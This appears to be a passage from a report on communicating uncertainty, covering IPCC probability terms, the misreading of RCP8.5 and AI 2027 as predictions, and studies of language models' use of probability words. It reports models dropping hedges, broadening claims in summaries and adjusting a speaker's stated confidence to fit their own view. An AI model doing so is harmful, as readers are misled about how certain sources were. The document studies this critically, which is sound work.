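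Imagining an event tends to make it seem more likely, so a vivid storyline could correct one person's complacency and make another overestimate the risk. Without a probability, readers have little way to tell whether they are overestimating. The Swiss civil protection office has a method that partly addresses this problem. It prepares three storylines of increasing severity for each kind of danger, and planners can describe how plausible a storyline is with statements such as "worldwide at least one similar event occurred before". An assistant could likewise cite a precedent when it has no probability estimate.

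The second reason is that storylines help planners make decisions by letting them start from something they need to protect and work backwards. In the Upper Colorado River Basin, researchers and water managers used three regional climate simulations to test a water supply system with and without a proposed change. For the "hotter and drier" storyline, they also considered how wildfires, beetles and dust on the snow might affect the water supply. Estimating the probability of that combination would have been very hard, but they could still find out whether the system would cope.

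The third reason is that storylines let scientists separate what they know well from what they know poorly. They are fairly sure that a warmer atmosphere holds more moisture, but much less sure how winds and storm tracks will change. In a storyline, they can assume a particular change in the winds and work out the consequences. For winter storms in central Europe and winter drying around the Mediterranean, the difference between the most extreme storylines was as large as the effect of several degrees of global warming.

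The last reason is that storylines guard against false precision. Scientists often run many climate models and treat the spread of results as a range of probabilities. But the models share some errors, so they may all miss the same outcome. Most regional models, for example, are too coarse to simulate short, intense summer downpours well. A percentage calculated from such models may look exact but describe only how the models behave.

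Averaging models can also produce a future that none of them predicts. Suppose half the models project 20 percent more rain in a region and half project 20 percent less. The average is no change, so a city that relies on it might prepare for neither floods nor drought. Two storylines, one wet and one dry, would be more useful. But they wouldn't show that the two outcomes are equally likely, and both could be wrong.

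Storylines reduce false precision by leaving out probabilities, which loses useful information when good evidence supports them. Shepherd and colleagues present storylines as an alternative for cases of deep uncertainty, where researchers don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them.

### Unlikely outcomes with serious consequences

The IPCC lists storylines of the physical climate among the key new topics in its 2021 report, along with "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes" such as the collapse of an ice sheet or warming well above the expected range.

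Earlier reports had trouble with such outcomes. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, explains that the 2007 report left rapid changes in ice-sheet flow out of its assessment but noted the omission. This matters for flood defences because a levee designed for the middle of the projected range could fail if the ice melts faster.

The 2021 report includes the higher possibility but keeps it separate from the likely range. Under the very high emissions scenario, Allan and colleagues put the likely rise in sea level by 2100 at 0.63 to 1.01 metres, with medium confidence. They add that a rise approaching 2 metres "cannot be ruled out", with low confidence, because scientists don't understand some ice-sheet processes well enough. In the accompanying graph, shading marks likely ranges and a dashed line marks the higher possibility, so even someone who looks only at the graph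 can see that these are different kinds of claim.

The full report uses storylines to explain which physical processes could cause the higher rise. It also shows both how high the sea might be in a given year and when it might reach a given level. A city whose flood barrier can cope with a one-metre rise probably finds the date more useful.

Under the guidance, authors should also judge a cause and its effects separately. Allan and colleagues have medium confidence that the Atlantic's main system of currents will not collapse abruptly before 2100. They find that a collapse would very likely cause abrupt changes in regional weather, such as a southward shift of the tropical rain belt and drying in Europe. Readers can learn that these effects are very likely if the currents collapse, without concluding that a collapse is likely. An assistant writing about an imagined disaster should separate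 the two in the same way.

The label "low-likelihood" can mislead, though, because Allan and colleagues apply it both to outcomes whose probability is low and to outcomes whose probability is "not well known". The IPCC judges that climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, is very likely between 2°C and 5°C, and it treats values outside that range as low-likelihood. If the remaining 10 percent is split evenly above and below the range, the chance of more than 5°C is about one in 20. Nobody has a comparable figure for the fastest melting of the ice sheets. A reader who sees the same label on both may think that scientists have shown rapid melting to be improbable. An assistant should say "the probability is unknown" in such cases.

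### Criticism of the IPCC's terms

The relationship between confidence and likelihood is the hardest part of the system to understand. The panel's first guidance, from 2000, defined confidence levels as probabilities, with "medium confidence" meaning 33 to 67 percent. In the 2010 guidance, confidence isn't a probability, so the same phrase means different things in older and newer reports.

Authors also disagree about the current rules. Some use confidence to judge the quality of a likelihood, while others see it as a substitute for one. The sea-level finding has both a "likely" range and "medium confidence". US intelligence rules would not allow a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence.

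Stating both likelihood and confidence can be useful. Allan and colleagues give a very likely range of 2°C to 5°C for climate sensitivity, with high confidence in the lower end but only medium confidence in the upper end. Most readers would probably find this easier to understand as "We have better evidence against values below 2°C than against values above 5°C."

Another criticism is that authors apply the terms inconsistently. For the 2007 report, each working group could choose its own approach. The groups have since shared one set of rules, but teams still interpret them differently. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* argues that confidence levels often come from expert judgement rather than a repeatable process. It recommends basing these levels on systematic reviews, which search for and combine studies by stated rules. This would make the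 judgements easier to check. However, the proposal covers only research that measures the effects of past policies, and many IPCC findings concern the future.

Some critics think the system encourages too many numbers. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* cites complaints that the panel's authors give probabilities even when the evidence doesn't support them. *Uncertainty* adds that the rules favour research that fits the scales. A small, detailed study of how one community responds to drought may be valuable, but its results are hard to grade on these scales and less likely to become key findings.

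Governments can also challenge precise terms. At the meeting to approve the 2021 summary, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" and repeatedly asked for official terms and numbers. *Uncertainty* describes these requests as partly a delaying tactic. Germany, by contrast, asked why the summary called it only "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more than the ocean. The authors replied that natural variations could temporarily hide the difference. Even a politically motivated challenge can be useful if it makes authors explain their wording.

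### The Seventh Assessment

Despite these criticisms, the panel used the 2010 guidance for both its Fifth and Sixth Assessments. For the Seventh, the IPCC (2026) invited experts to review the first draft of the physical science report between 10 August and 2 October 2026, and it plans to publish the synthesis by late 2029. Its announcement lists several methods documents that the panel is writing or revising, including the 1994 guidelines on climate impacts, but not the guidance on uncertainty. That is only weak evidence that the guidance will stay the same, though any change would now come after the first draft.

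The emissions scenarios are changing. PINA, a Pacific news organisation, quotes the panel's chair, Jim Skea, as saying that the highest emissions in the previous set are no longer plausible, partly because of progress in clean energy. Many of the lowest-emissions scenarios no longer fit recent trends either, because global emissions haven't fallen enough. Ruling out scenarios at both ends is a judgement about which ones could happen, but it doesn't give probabilities to those that remain. Skea also cautioned that the range of possible warming may not narrow as much as the range of emissions.

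## What happened when two well-known scenarios were read as forecasts?

RCP8.5 is a path of very high greenhouse gas emissions that climate scientists have used since 2011. *AI 2027* is a story about companies that build AI better than any human expert. RCP8.5 had no assigned probability, in keeping with the IPCC's usual practice for emissions scenarios, while *AI 2027* came with its own forecasts. Many readers took both as predictions of what would happen.

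### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 was the highest of four emissions paths that scientists prepared for climate modellers. The 8.5 is the change that greenhouse gases would cause in the Earth's energy balance by 2100, in watts per square metre. The path sat near the 90th percentile of the "baseline" scenarios available in 2011, which were those without climate policy (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, *Factcheck*, 2026). In 2013 the IPCC's best estimate was that it would warm the world by 4.3°C by 2081–2100.

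The 90th percentile doesn't mean that RCP8.5 had a 10 percent chance, because counting published scenarios doesn't measure probability. The ranking also assumes that governments adopt no climate policy.

Some research papers called RCP8.5 "business as usual", which suggests that the world will follow it unless somebody acts. Hausfather, Peters and Forster, in *On the death of RCP8.5*, partly blame a breakdown in communication between the energy modellers who build scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. They note that many other equally plausible baselines had lower emissions. Detlef van Vuuren, who has long helped develop emissions scenarios, told McSweeney and colleagues that RCP8.5 has "never been a likely outcome".

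RCP8.5 looked less extreme in 2011 than it does now, because global emissions had risen 30 percent in a decade and coal use had risen nearly 50 percent. Emissions then grew more slowly, and over the past decade they have stayed closer to RCP4.5, one of the middle paths. In 2017 two researchers pointed out that RCP8.5 would require five times as much coal use by the end of the century, which they called "exceptionally unlikely". Hausfather and Peters argued in *Nature* in 2020 that people should stop presenting the worst case as the most likely one.

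Treating RCP8.5 as the expected future also exaggerates how much progress the world has made. RCP8.5 leads to about 4.5°C of warming in 2100, compared with about 2.8°C in a new scenario based on current policies, so policy and cheaper clean energy appear to have prevented 1.7°C of warming. Hausfather and colleagues think the average baseline, at about 3.5°C, is a fairer comparison, which reduces the figure to 0.7°C. They add that nobody can know what emissions would otherwise have been.

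### The new scenarios and President Trump's post

In April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out seven new scenarios for the next round of climate modelling in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They left out emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 and its successor, saying such levels "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewables, climate policies and recent emissions trends.

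They call a scenario "plausible" if its likelihood is non-negligible, which they say is a subjective judgement. They give no probabilities because the available methods depend on choices that many researchers don't share. But they say they designed the new "High" scenario to be "as high as plausible" and expect it to be less likely than the scenarios in the middle, so it would be hard to call it "business as usual".

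On 16 May 2026, President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had just admitted that its projections under RCP8.5 were wrong. The IPCC had made no such admission. It responded that it doesn't own the scenarios or run models, and that the new paper came from the wider research community.

The post also treated an emissions path as a failed forecast. RCP8.5 described what might follow if emissions rose very fast, so slower growth doesn't show that it was wrong. A scenario judged implausible in 2026 may still have been plausible in 2011. Chris Smith, who helped develop the new scenarios, thinks RCP8.5 was still a plausible future in 2010. Hausfather and colleagues are less sure, saying that a tripling of emissions by 2100 may never have been very plausible, though a doubling was possible.

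The White House had made a better criticism a year earlier, when it correctly noted in a May 2025 executive order that scientists had warned against presenting RCP8.5 as a likely outcome. That criticism was about how people used the scenario, whereas Trump said in his post that the scenario itself had failed.

Dropping the highest emissions path doesn't rule out high warming either. The new High scenario leads to about 3.3°C of warming in 2100, with a range of 2.5°C to 4.4°C. Under the medium scenario, Hausfather and colleagues put the chance of at least 4°C at about 2 percent. These estimates assume that emissions follow the given scenario, and they are preliminary because the researchers used illustrative versions of the scenarios.

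Scientists still disagree about which scenarios are plausible. In *Plausible Scenarios Still Indicate 2°C to 3°C*, Pielke (2026), a long-standing critic of RCP8.5, keeps only scenarios that fit recent emissions and near-term projections. None of them has median warming above 3°C. The High scenario passes Van Vuuren and colleagues' test but fails Pielke's. Without an agreed probability for "plausible", it's hard to tell how much they disagree.

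### Why scientists still want a high scenario

The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt defends high-end scenarios in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* (2026) with examples where it doesn't matter how likely the scenarios are. In one example, researchers used the high-end scenario RCP8.5 and a low-emissions path to study how ice sheets would melt. Even with RCP8.5, none of the models showed Greenland's ice melting as fast as it already was. If a model underestimates how strongly ice responds to warming, running it with more warming than anyone expects may produce a more realistic amount of melting.

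High scenarios also let scientists study a world that is 3°C or 4°C warmer. For its last assessment, the IPCC averaged the results of climate models at the point when each reached a given level of warming. The highest scenario was the only one in which enough models reached 3°C and 4°C. The emissions that led to that warming hardly matter for this purpose, so scientists can use the scenario without predicting that it will happen. Strong warming also stands out more clearly from natural variation, so scientists can measure its effects more precisely.

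Schmidt agrees that people have misused scenarios. Consultants and banks have treated the projections as predictions, and people planning for climate change have often assumed that one path was the most likely. These planners, like an engineer planning a sea wall, need some idea of which futures are likely.

### *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, tells a month-by-month story about a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over AI research in 2027 and soon far surpass humans. The story then splits into two endings, one more hopeful than the other. Accompanying research addressed questions such as when AI would outperform human programmers.

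The *AI 2027* website makes it hard to tell whether the story is an estimate or a scenario. It calls the story the authors' "best guess" and says their goal is "predictive accuracy", but also says the story shows "one of many possible futures". Its description for search engines is "A research-backed AI scenario forecast". By contrast, USGS says plainly that its HayWired earthquake scenario is not a prediction.

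#### The most likely year and the median year

"AI 2027" uses that year partly because its authors considered it the most likely one for AI to reach this level. The most likely year is called the mode. The median is the year by which there is a 50 percent chance that AI has reached this level, and it can be years later. For example, an invented forecast could have a mode of 2027 and a median of 2030.

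| Year of arrival | Chance in that year | Chance by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 18% | 23% |
| 2028 | 14% | 37% |
| 2029 | 11% | 48% |
| 2030 | 9% | 57% |
| 2031 or later | 43%, spread thinly over decades | 100% |

No single year is more likely than 2027, but the forecaster thinks there is a 77 percent chance that the event will come later. The mode is earlier than the median because the event can't come much before 2027 but could come much later. A story has to be set in a particular year, so the mode is a reasonable choice. But a reader who sees only that year can't tell whether its probability is 18 percent or 80 percent.

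The authors' real forecasts followed a similar pattern. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from the AI Futures Project, which produced the story, gives two authors' medians for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that beats top human experts at virtually all tasks. When the story came out, Daniel Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031. Kokotajlo's had been 2027 when work on the first draft began in January 2024, and moved to 2028 two months before publication.

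#### What the newspapers got wrong

The two authors later pushed their medians back.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Newspapers were therefore right to report a delay, but AI Futures Project listed several errors in their articles in January 2026. *The Guardian*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* implied that the authors had been confident about 2027. Some papers, including *The Washington Post*, compared the old mode with a new median or with the output of a new model. A journalist who made the same mistake with the invented forecast above would report a three-year delay, from 2027 to 2030, even though the forecaster hadn't changed anything.

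The new model's website made this harder to follow. By default, it showed the result of setting every input to its median, which isn't the same as the median result. Suppose a project has two independent steps, and each takes one, two or four years with equal probability. Each step has a median of two years, so the medians add up to four years. But the median total across the nine possible combinations is five years. The default also used Lifland's inputs, but several newspapers presented the result as Kokotajlo's view.

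The authors accepted some of the blame, because they hadn't displayed their old medians or new mode very prominently. They changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs. In November 2025, more than seven months after the story was published, they had also added a note to it explaining that 2027 was their mode and that their medians were "somewhat longer".

### Was the research as rigorous as it looked?

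In June 2025 the blogger and computational physicist titotal criticised AI 2027's forecast of when AI would outperform human programmers. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025) objected that AI 2027 had attached a rough model to a short story and presented it as rigorous research, and that some people were making life decisions based on it. titotal had no objection to speculative stories or rough models themselves.

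Part of the model extrapolates the length of the tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long they take a human. The model assigns about a 40 percent probability to a curve on which each doubling in length takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes about 4.1 and the third about 3.6. An infinite number of doublings takes 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months in total. The curve therefore reaches tasks of infinite length before the end of 2029, whether AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes or a billionth of a second.

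A curve like this can still work over a short period, and the model stopped using it once AI reached a certain level. But titotal found little evidence for choosing it over others. To show how much the choice matters, titotal drew six curves that arguably fit the same data. Five of them put AI that outperforms human programmers between less than a year and about ten years away, and the sixth never reached that level.

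titotal also found that the authors had shared a graph of AI progress that their model hadn't produced. Lifland confirmed that they had meant it only to give a rough idea. This matters because people compared new AI results with the graph and took a good match as support for the forecast.

Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the graph didn't represent the model well, dropped one of their arguments and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, but they didn't accept the main criticism. They thought that a forecaster has to use judgement where data is missing, and that AI outperforming human programmers by 2027 remained "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent's office had caused confusion with the same phrase in 1951, but Lifland and Kokotajlo also reported that their updated models gave a probability of roughly 25 to 40 percent by the end of 2027.

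*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes titotal's work but argues that titotal sometimes expects forecasts to match past data too closely. A forecast that relies on judgement can still be a reasonable estimate, as long as readers know how much of it is judgement. titotal's criticism of the presentation is stronger, because a casual reader could easily have thought that the data determined the dates.

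Lifland considered adding a more prominent warning that the forecast relied on judgement, but hesitated because some readers might then dismiss it as useless. The worry was reasonable, but in the experiments on trust, vague statements of uncertainty damaged trust more than ranges did. Displaying the range of dates more prominently might have worked better.

### The forecast moves back to 2027

*AI 2027* contains dated figures, so its authors could check some of them. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on the quantitative measures had reached about 65 percent of the story's pace, which they later revised to about 75 percent. The check is useful but can't show whether the authors were well calibrated, because the story's details have no probabilities attached.

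Their forecasts then started moving earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026), Kokotajlo's median for AI that can replace human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A much bigger change came in November, when *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. It defines this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AGI will arrive before 2028.

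The main new evidence came from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks studying progress at the AI company Anthropic. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent range 1.5 to 2.8). METR also guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, but said this figure was very uncertain.

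Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would speed up progress to about 1.7 times its previous rate. Lifland and colleagues use that figure and say the speed-up is about five months ahead of the one in *AI 2027*. They extended recent trends in several ways and got dates from early 2027 to mid-2028 for the superhuman researcher.

The forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development substantially, though its authors want companies and governments to do so. The overall chance of AGI before 2028 is therefore lower than the chance under that assumption. The update's subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All", leaves out both the assumption and the probabilities.

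The new forecast covers a few of the story's milestones but not its plot, so it doesn't turn the story into an estimate. AI could take over research in 2027 without any company behaving like OpenBrain, and the story's two endings can't both happen.

A superhuman AI researcher appearing in 2027 would not show that the 2025 model was sound, either. The authors moved their forecasts later and then earlier as evidence came in, while the story remained set in 2027. As recently as August 2026, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4 percent chance of a speed-up this large by November. The new dates are based mostly on METR's findings, and titotal's objections to the original curve would still apply.

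### Where the two misreadings came from

| Possible cause | RCP8.5 | *AI 2027* |
|---|---|---|
| Title | A technical code that doesn't suggest a likely future | A year that looks like a predicted date |
| Missing probability | Its developers gave none | The authors had forecasts but didn't make their medians prominent |
| Third parties | Researchers called it "business as usual" | Newspapers compared a mode with a median |
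| Readers | Banks and consultants wanted predictions | Many saw detailed research and assumed that it supported the date |

The biggest problem with RCP8.5 was probably that other researchers labeled it "business as usual". Its developers had described it as a high-end path without climate policy, but the label was shorter and easier to repeat. A probability might have prevented the confusion, but the developers had no agreed way to calculate one. Repeating that RCP8.5 was near the top of the published baselines would have helped even without a probability.

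The authors bear more of the responsibility in the case of *AI 2027*, because they chose the title and had the median dates needed to put it in context. A line under the title such as "Our median dates for AGI are 2028 and 2031" would have been more informative than the general statements about uncertainty elsewhere on the site. Experiments on labels give no reason to expect that it would have stopped every misleading headline. Some people also have political reasons to misread a scenario, as Trump's post suggests.

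An AI assistant that writes "Scientists predicted 4.3°C of warming" or "Experts predicted AGI in 2027" would repeat the mistakes of the researchers and journalists who passed these scenarios on. It could write instead that RCP8.5 would have led to about 4.3°C of warming if emissions had risen very fast without climate policy, and that its developers gave no probability for this. For *AI 2027*, it could say that the story is set in the year its authors considered most likely, then give their latest forecast with its date and the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

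## Do models use probability words as readers do, and keep them in summaries?

Researchers and journalists helped make RCP8.5 and *AI 2027* look like predictions by retelling them without their context. AI assistants now do much of this retelling, because people ask them to summarise reports, explain research and polish emails. To retell an estimate accurately, an assistant has to interpret words like "likely" roughly as people do and keep them in the new text. Tests suggest that larger models are fairly good at interpreting these words, but that many models are poor at keeping them.

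### Turning words into numbers

The usual test is to give a model a probability word, ask for a percentage and compare the answer with people's. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) put words into sentences such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked how probable the launch was. GPT-4's typical answer matched people's for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". It differed by 15 percentage points for "likely" and by 10 for "probable" and "unlikely".

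A study published in a journal in 2026 compared what people and GPT-4 mean by probability words. In a news article from the researchers' institute, *When "Probably" Isn't Enough*, Ballon reports that people often take "likely" to mean a probability of about two-thirds, while GPT-4 often put it at about four-fifths. A government official could therefore underestimate a risk described as "likely" in an AI briefing.

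Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) found closer agreement in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*. They scored each answer by the percentage of people who had given the same one. If 25 percent of people put "likely" at 70, a model that answers 70 scores 25. GPT-4 averaged 24.4, the average person scored 17.6, and the highest possible score was 27.6. GPT-4 was therefore better than the average person at giving the most common answer.

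In *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*, Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2024) used phrases from investment and medical advice. According to Belem and colleagues, GPT-4 differed from people in that study no more than people differed from one another.

These results don't contradict those of Tang and colleagues, who counted the words on which a model differed significantly from people. A model can place "probable" 10 points above the readers' average and still be closer to that average than many individual readers are.

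*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, on each word on its own. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do but generally gave them slightly higher percentages. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 percent for the models and 37 percent for people. The models also gave "unlikely" a higher percentage than people do, so a patient who reads "side effects are unlikely" may feel safer than the model's figure justifies.

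The language of the question can matter too. When Tang and colleagues translated their sentences into Chinese, GPT-4's typical figure for "we doubt" moved by 40 points and GPT-3.5's by 65. One possible reason is that a common Chinese word for "doubt" can also mean "suspect", which implies that the claim is likely.

### Why one study found something much stranger

*"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* reports scores of 36 percent for GPT-4o's "very likely" and 0 for its "likely", compared with 85 and 66 percent for people. These figures come from a different task than the other studies used, which may be why they seem to contradict those studies.

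| Study | Models | Words | Human benchmark | What the model had to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 5, including GPT-4 | 17 | Survey of 123 people | Read a word in a sentence and give a percentage |
| Maloney and colleagues | GPT-4 | 23 | People given the same phrases | Judge phrases used in advice |
| Belem and colleagues | 10, including GPT-4o | 14 | 94 people | Say how sure a named speaker is |
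| *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* | 19, including GPT-5.5 | 11 | Averages from 20 earlier studies | Read a word alone and give a percentage |
| *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* | 7, including GPT-4o | 115 in the human table | About 336 ratings per phrase | Answer questions and choose words to show how sure it is |

In the last study, the researchers had GPT-4o answer science questions and include probability words in its answers. They then calculated which score for each word best predicted whether the answers containing it were right, rather than asking GPT-4o what a word such as "likely" means.

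A model can interpret a probability word correctly and still misapply it. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions. It labels 95 answers "certain", of which 93 are right, and labels its answers to the five hardest questions "likely", of which one is right. If asked, the model might well put "likely" at 75 percent, but only 20 percent of its "likely" answers are right.

The exact scores should also be read with caution. "Absolutely certain" scores exactly 100 percent and "likely" exactly 0, which suggests that the researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 100. Some words are rare in the answers, which makes their scores unstable. The order of the words is probably more informative than the percentages, although it places "likely" below "I think", the reverse of their order in the human ratings.

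#### From number to word and back

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* also tested whether each model converts between numbers and probability words consistently. The researchers gave a model a number and asked for a matching word, then gave it that word in a separate conversation and asked for a number. If a model turns 72 into "likely" and "likely" into 75, its error is three points. Each model did this 150 times.

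Some error is unavoidable because each word covers many numbers. If a model divides the scale into *k* equal ranges and always returns the middle of the range, its average error is 25/*k* points, or about 3.6 points with seven ranges. A model that always answers 50, whatever the question, has an average error of 25 points.

| Model | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.6 |
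| GPT-4o | 7.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 27.7 |

The large models did well, but four small ones did worse than always answering 50 percent. This matters because companies often use small models for cheap, routine jobs such as summarising messages. But a low error doesn't show that readers will understand the model, because a model that always used "unlikely" for 90 percent and turned it back into 90 percent would have no error.

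### When a model disagrees with the speaker

An assistant that summarises someone else's forecast has to report how sure that person was, whatever its training suggests about the subject. Belem and colleagues tested this by asking models what a named speaker believed. The models could not check some of the statements, such as whether the speaker's boss has two pets. Other statements were about common knowledge, such as the capital of Peru, and half of these were false.

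The models gave lower numbers when the statement was false, even though only the speaker's confidence should have mattered. The average gap was 7 points for the six models that agreed best with people, and for "possible" it was nearly 50 points. People showed a much smaller gap. In a second set of 400 statements, nine of the ten models again gave significantly lower numbers for false statements.

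The same thing can happen in ordinary writing. In June 2024 the researchers gave ChatGPT two passages with the same structure and asked it to write a headline for each. In one, scientists believed it was "probable" that human activity is the main driver of climate change, and ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" this. In the other, scientists believed it was "probable" that early vaccination increases the chance of autism, and ChatGPT wrote that a study "suggests" a "possible" link.

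Both changes made the headline more accurate, because the evidence for the first claim is overwhelming and the evidence against the second is strong. But both misreported how sure the scientists in the passage were. An assistant could instead report the scientists' view as they gave it, then add as its own comment that other evidence contradicts it.

It isn't clear whether newer models still do this. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* tested newer models on probability words alone, with no statement for the models to agree or disagree with.

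### Turning statistics into words

Tang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 changed its words when the statistics changed. They gave it 20 heights and asked how likely the next one was to fall below a certain value. It had to choose one of five phrases, and the researchers used people's interpretations of the phrases to decide which was right. Here are the correct answers for one set of heights.

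| Question | Share of the 20 heights | Correct phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Below 99? | 60% | Maybe |
| Below 96? | 40% | Unlikely |
| Below 93? | 30% | Unlikely |
| Below 89? | 10% | Almost certainly not |
| Below 80? | 10% | Almost certainly not |

One of the tests checked only that the phrases never moved in the wrong direction as the values changed. GPT-4 scored almost perfectly, but largely because it kept choosing the same phrase. Answering "maybe" to all five questions would pass this test, even though four of the answers would be wrong. On a stricter test, which also required the phrase to change whenever the correct phrase did, GPT-4's score dropped steeply but still beat random guessing.

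Telling GPT-4 to calculate the probability first helped it choose the correct phrase more often but didn't significantly improve the other scores. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models are far better at arithmetic. The test is still worth copying, because an assistant that writes "may" for both a 10 percent and a 60 percent risk tells the reader very little, even though neither statement is false.

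### Summaries that claim too much

A summary can keep every probability word and still claim more than the original. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they came from. They looked for three changes:

- A result about particular patients becomes a general claim. One study found that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.
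- The past tense becomes the present. Coffee "did not" cause more irregular heartbeats in a study, and in the summary it "does not".
- A finding becomes advice. Results that supported a Mediterranean diet for heart patients became a statement that doctors should consider it as the preferred diet.

The new claim about dulaglutide could affect a prescription, but a change of tense like the one for coffee is often harmless. Peters and Chin-Yee counted both the same way and didn't judge whether the broader claims were true. Their percentages therefore measure how often summaries went beyond their sources, not how often they misled anyone.

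The study tested the newer models on 100 medical abstracts. It used a simple request for a summary and, for some models, a second request that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Summaries that broadened a claim, simple request | Summaries that broadened a claim, accuracy request |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 71% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48% | 61% |
| DeepSeek | 29% | 67% |
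| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22% | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 8% |

Asking for accuracy made most models worse. Peters and Chin-Yee don't know why, but suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, just as people told not to think of a pink elephant often do. They also suspect that training contributes to the broader problem, because people who rate a model's answers may prefer broad, confident claims.

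Some of the paper's most striking figures are easy to misread because they compare odds. It reports that LLaMA 3.3's summaries were 39 times as likely as the abstracts to contain a broad claim. But 20 percent of the abstracts contained one, and 89 percent of the summaries did after a simple request, which is about four and a half times the share.

Writers can shorten a text without broadening its claims. Peters and Chin-Yee also looked at 100 medical articles that experts had summarised for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, but the odds of a broad claim were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. University press offices, which have more reason to exaggerate, might broaden claims more than the experts did.

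Newer models have replaced all ten, so the percentages may no longer hold. But the large differences between models from the same period suggest that the problem depends on how developers build and train them.

#### Starting from the abstract

An assistant may also start from a source that states its findings too confidently. Many articles are behind paywalls, so a model may have access only to the abstract. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had a model rate how strongly different sections of articles from eight journals stated the main result. In six of the journals, the discussion section was the most cautious, so an assistant that reads only the abstract will miss some of that caution.

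Thelwall relied on one model's ratings and didn't check them against human readers' ratings, reasoning that users receive the model's interpretation. The study also didn't test whether summaries of abstracts are worded more confidently than summaries of full articles. An assistant that has seen only an abstract can easily say so, so that readers can decide whether to look up the article.

### What happens to hedges

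A doctor may order another scan for "possible pneumonia" but would treat "pneumonia". *Possible or Definite?* (2026) had three models summarise clinical texts for doctors and rewrite them for patients. Under the baseline instructions, when a finding appeared in the new text, the models kept its original level of uncertainty only 34 to 46 percent of the time. In 38 to 45 percent of cases, they removed the hedge and presented the finding as definite.

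The rewrites for patients distorted uncertainty more than the summaries for doctors did, probably because simplifying a text involves changing more of it and a hedge can look like clutter. Patients are also less likely than doctors to notice that something is missing.

Common quality checks may not catch weakened hedges. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026), models rewrote texts several times, and the hedges weakened while scores for similarity in meaning to the original stayed high. "The shadow may be a tumour" and "The shadow is a tumour" share nearly all their words and most of their meaning, so a score based on overall similarity barely separates them.

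The loss is worse when AI systems pass text to each other, as teams of AI agents often do. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) followed information through 100 retellings by AI. Hedged language had a half-life of one retelling, so about half of it was gone after the first, and only about one hedge in eight would survive three. The facts they qualified often survived, so a tentative claim could end up looking certain.

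The researchers then told the model at the end of the chain to present the information to a human reader. The average number of tracked details that survived rose only from 8.7 to 8.8. A model can't restore a hedge it never received, so each system in the chain has to preserve it.

### Opinions in news summaries

News stories separate opinion from fact mainly by naming who said what. If a story reports that a minister called the budget reckless, a summary that mentions "the reckless budget" presents the minister's opinion as fact. In *Lost Before Translation*, quotations faded within one to three retellings, while places, organisations and the main people lasted much longer. A retold story may therefore still name the minister and the budget but no longer show whose opinion it was.

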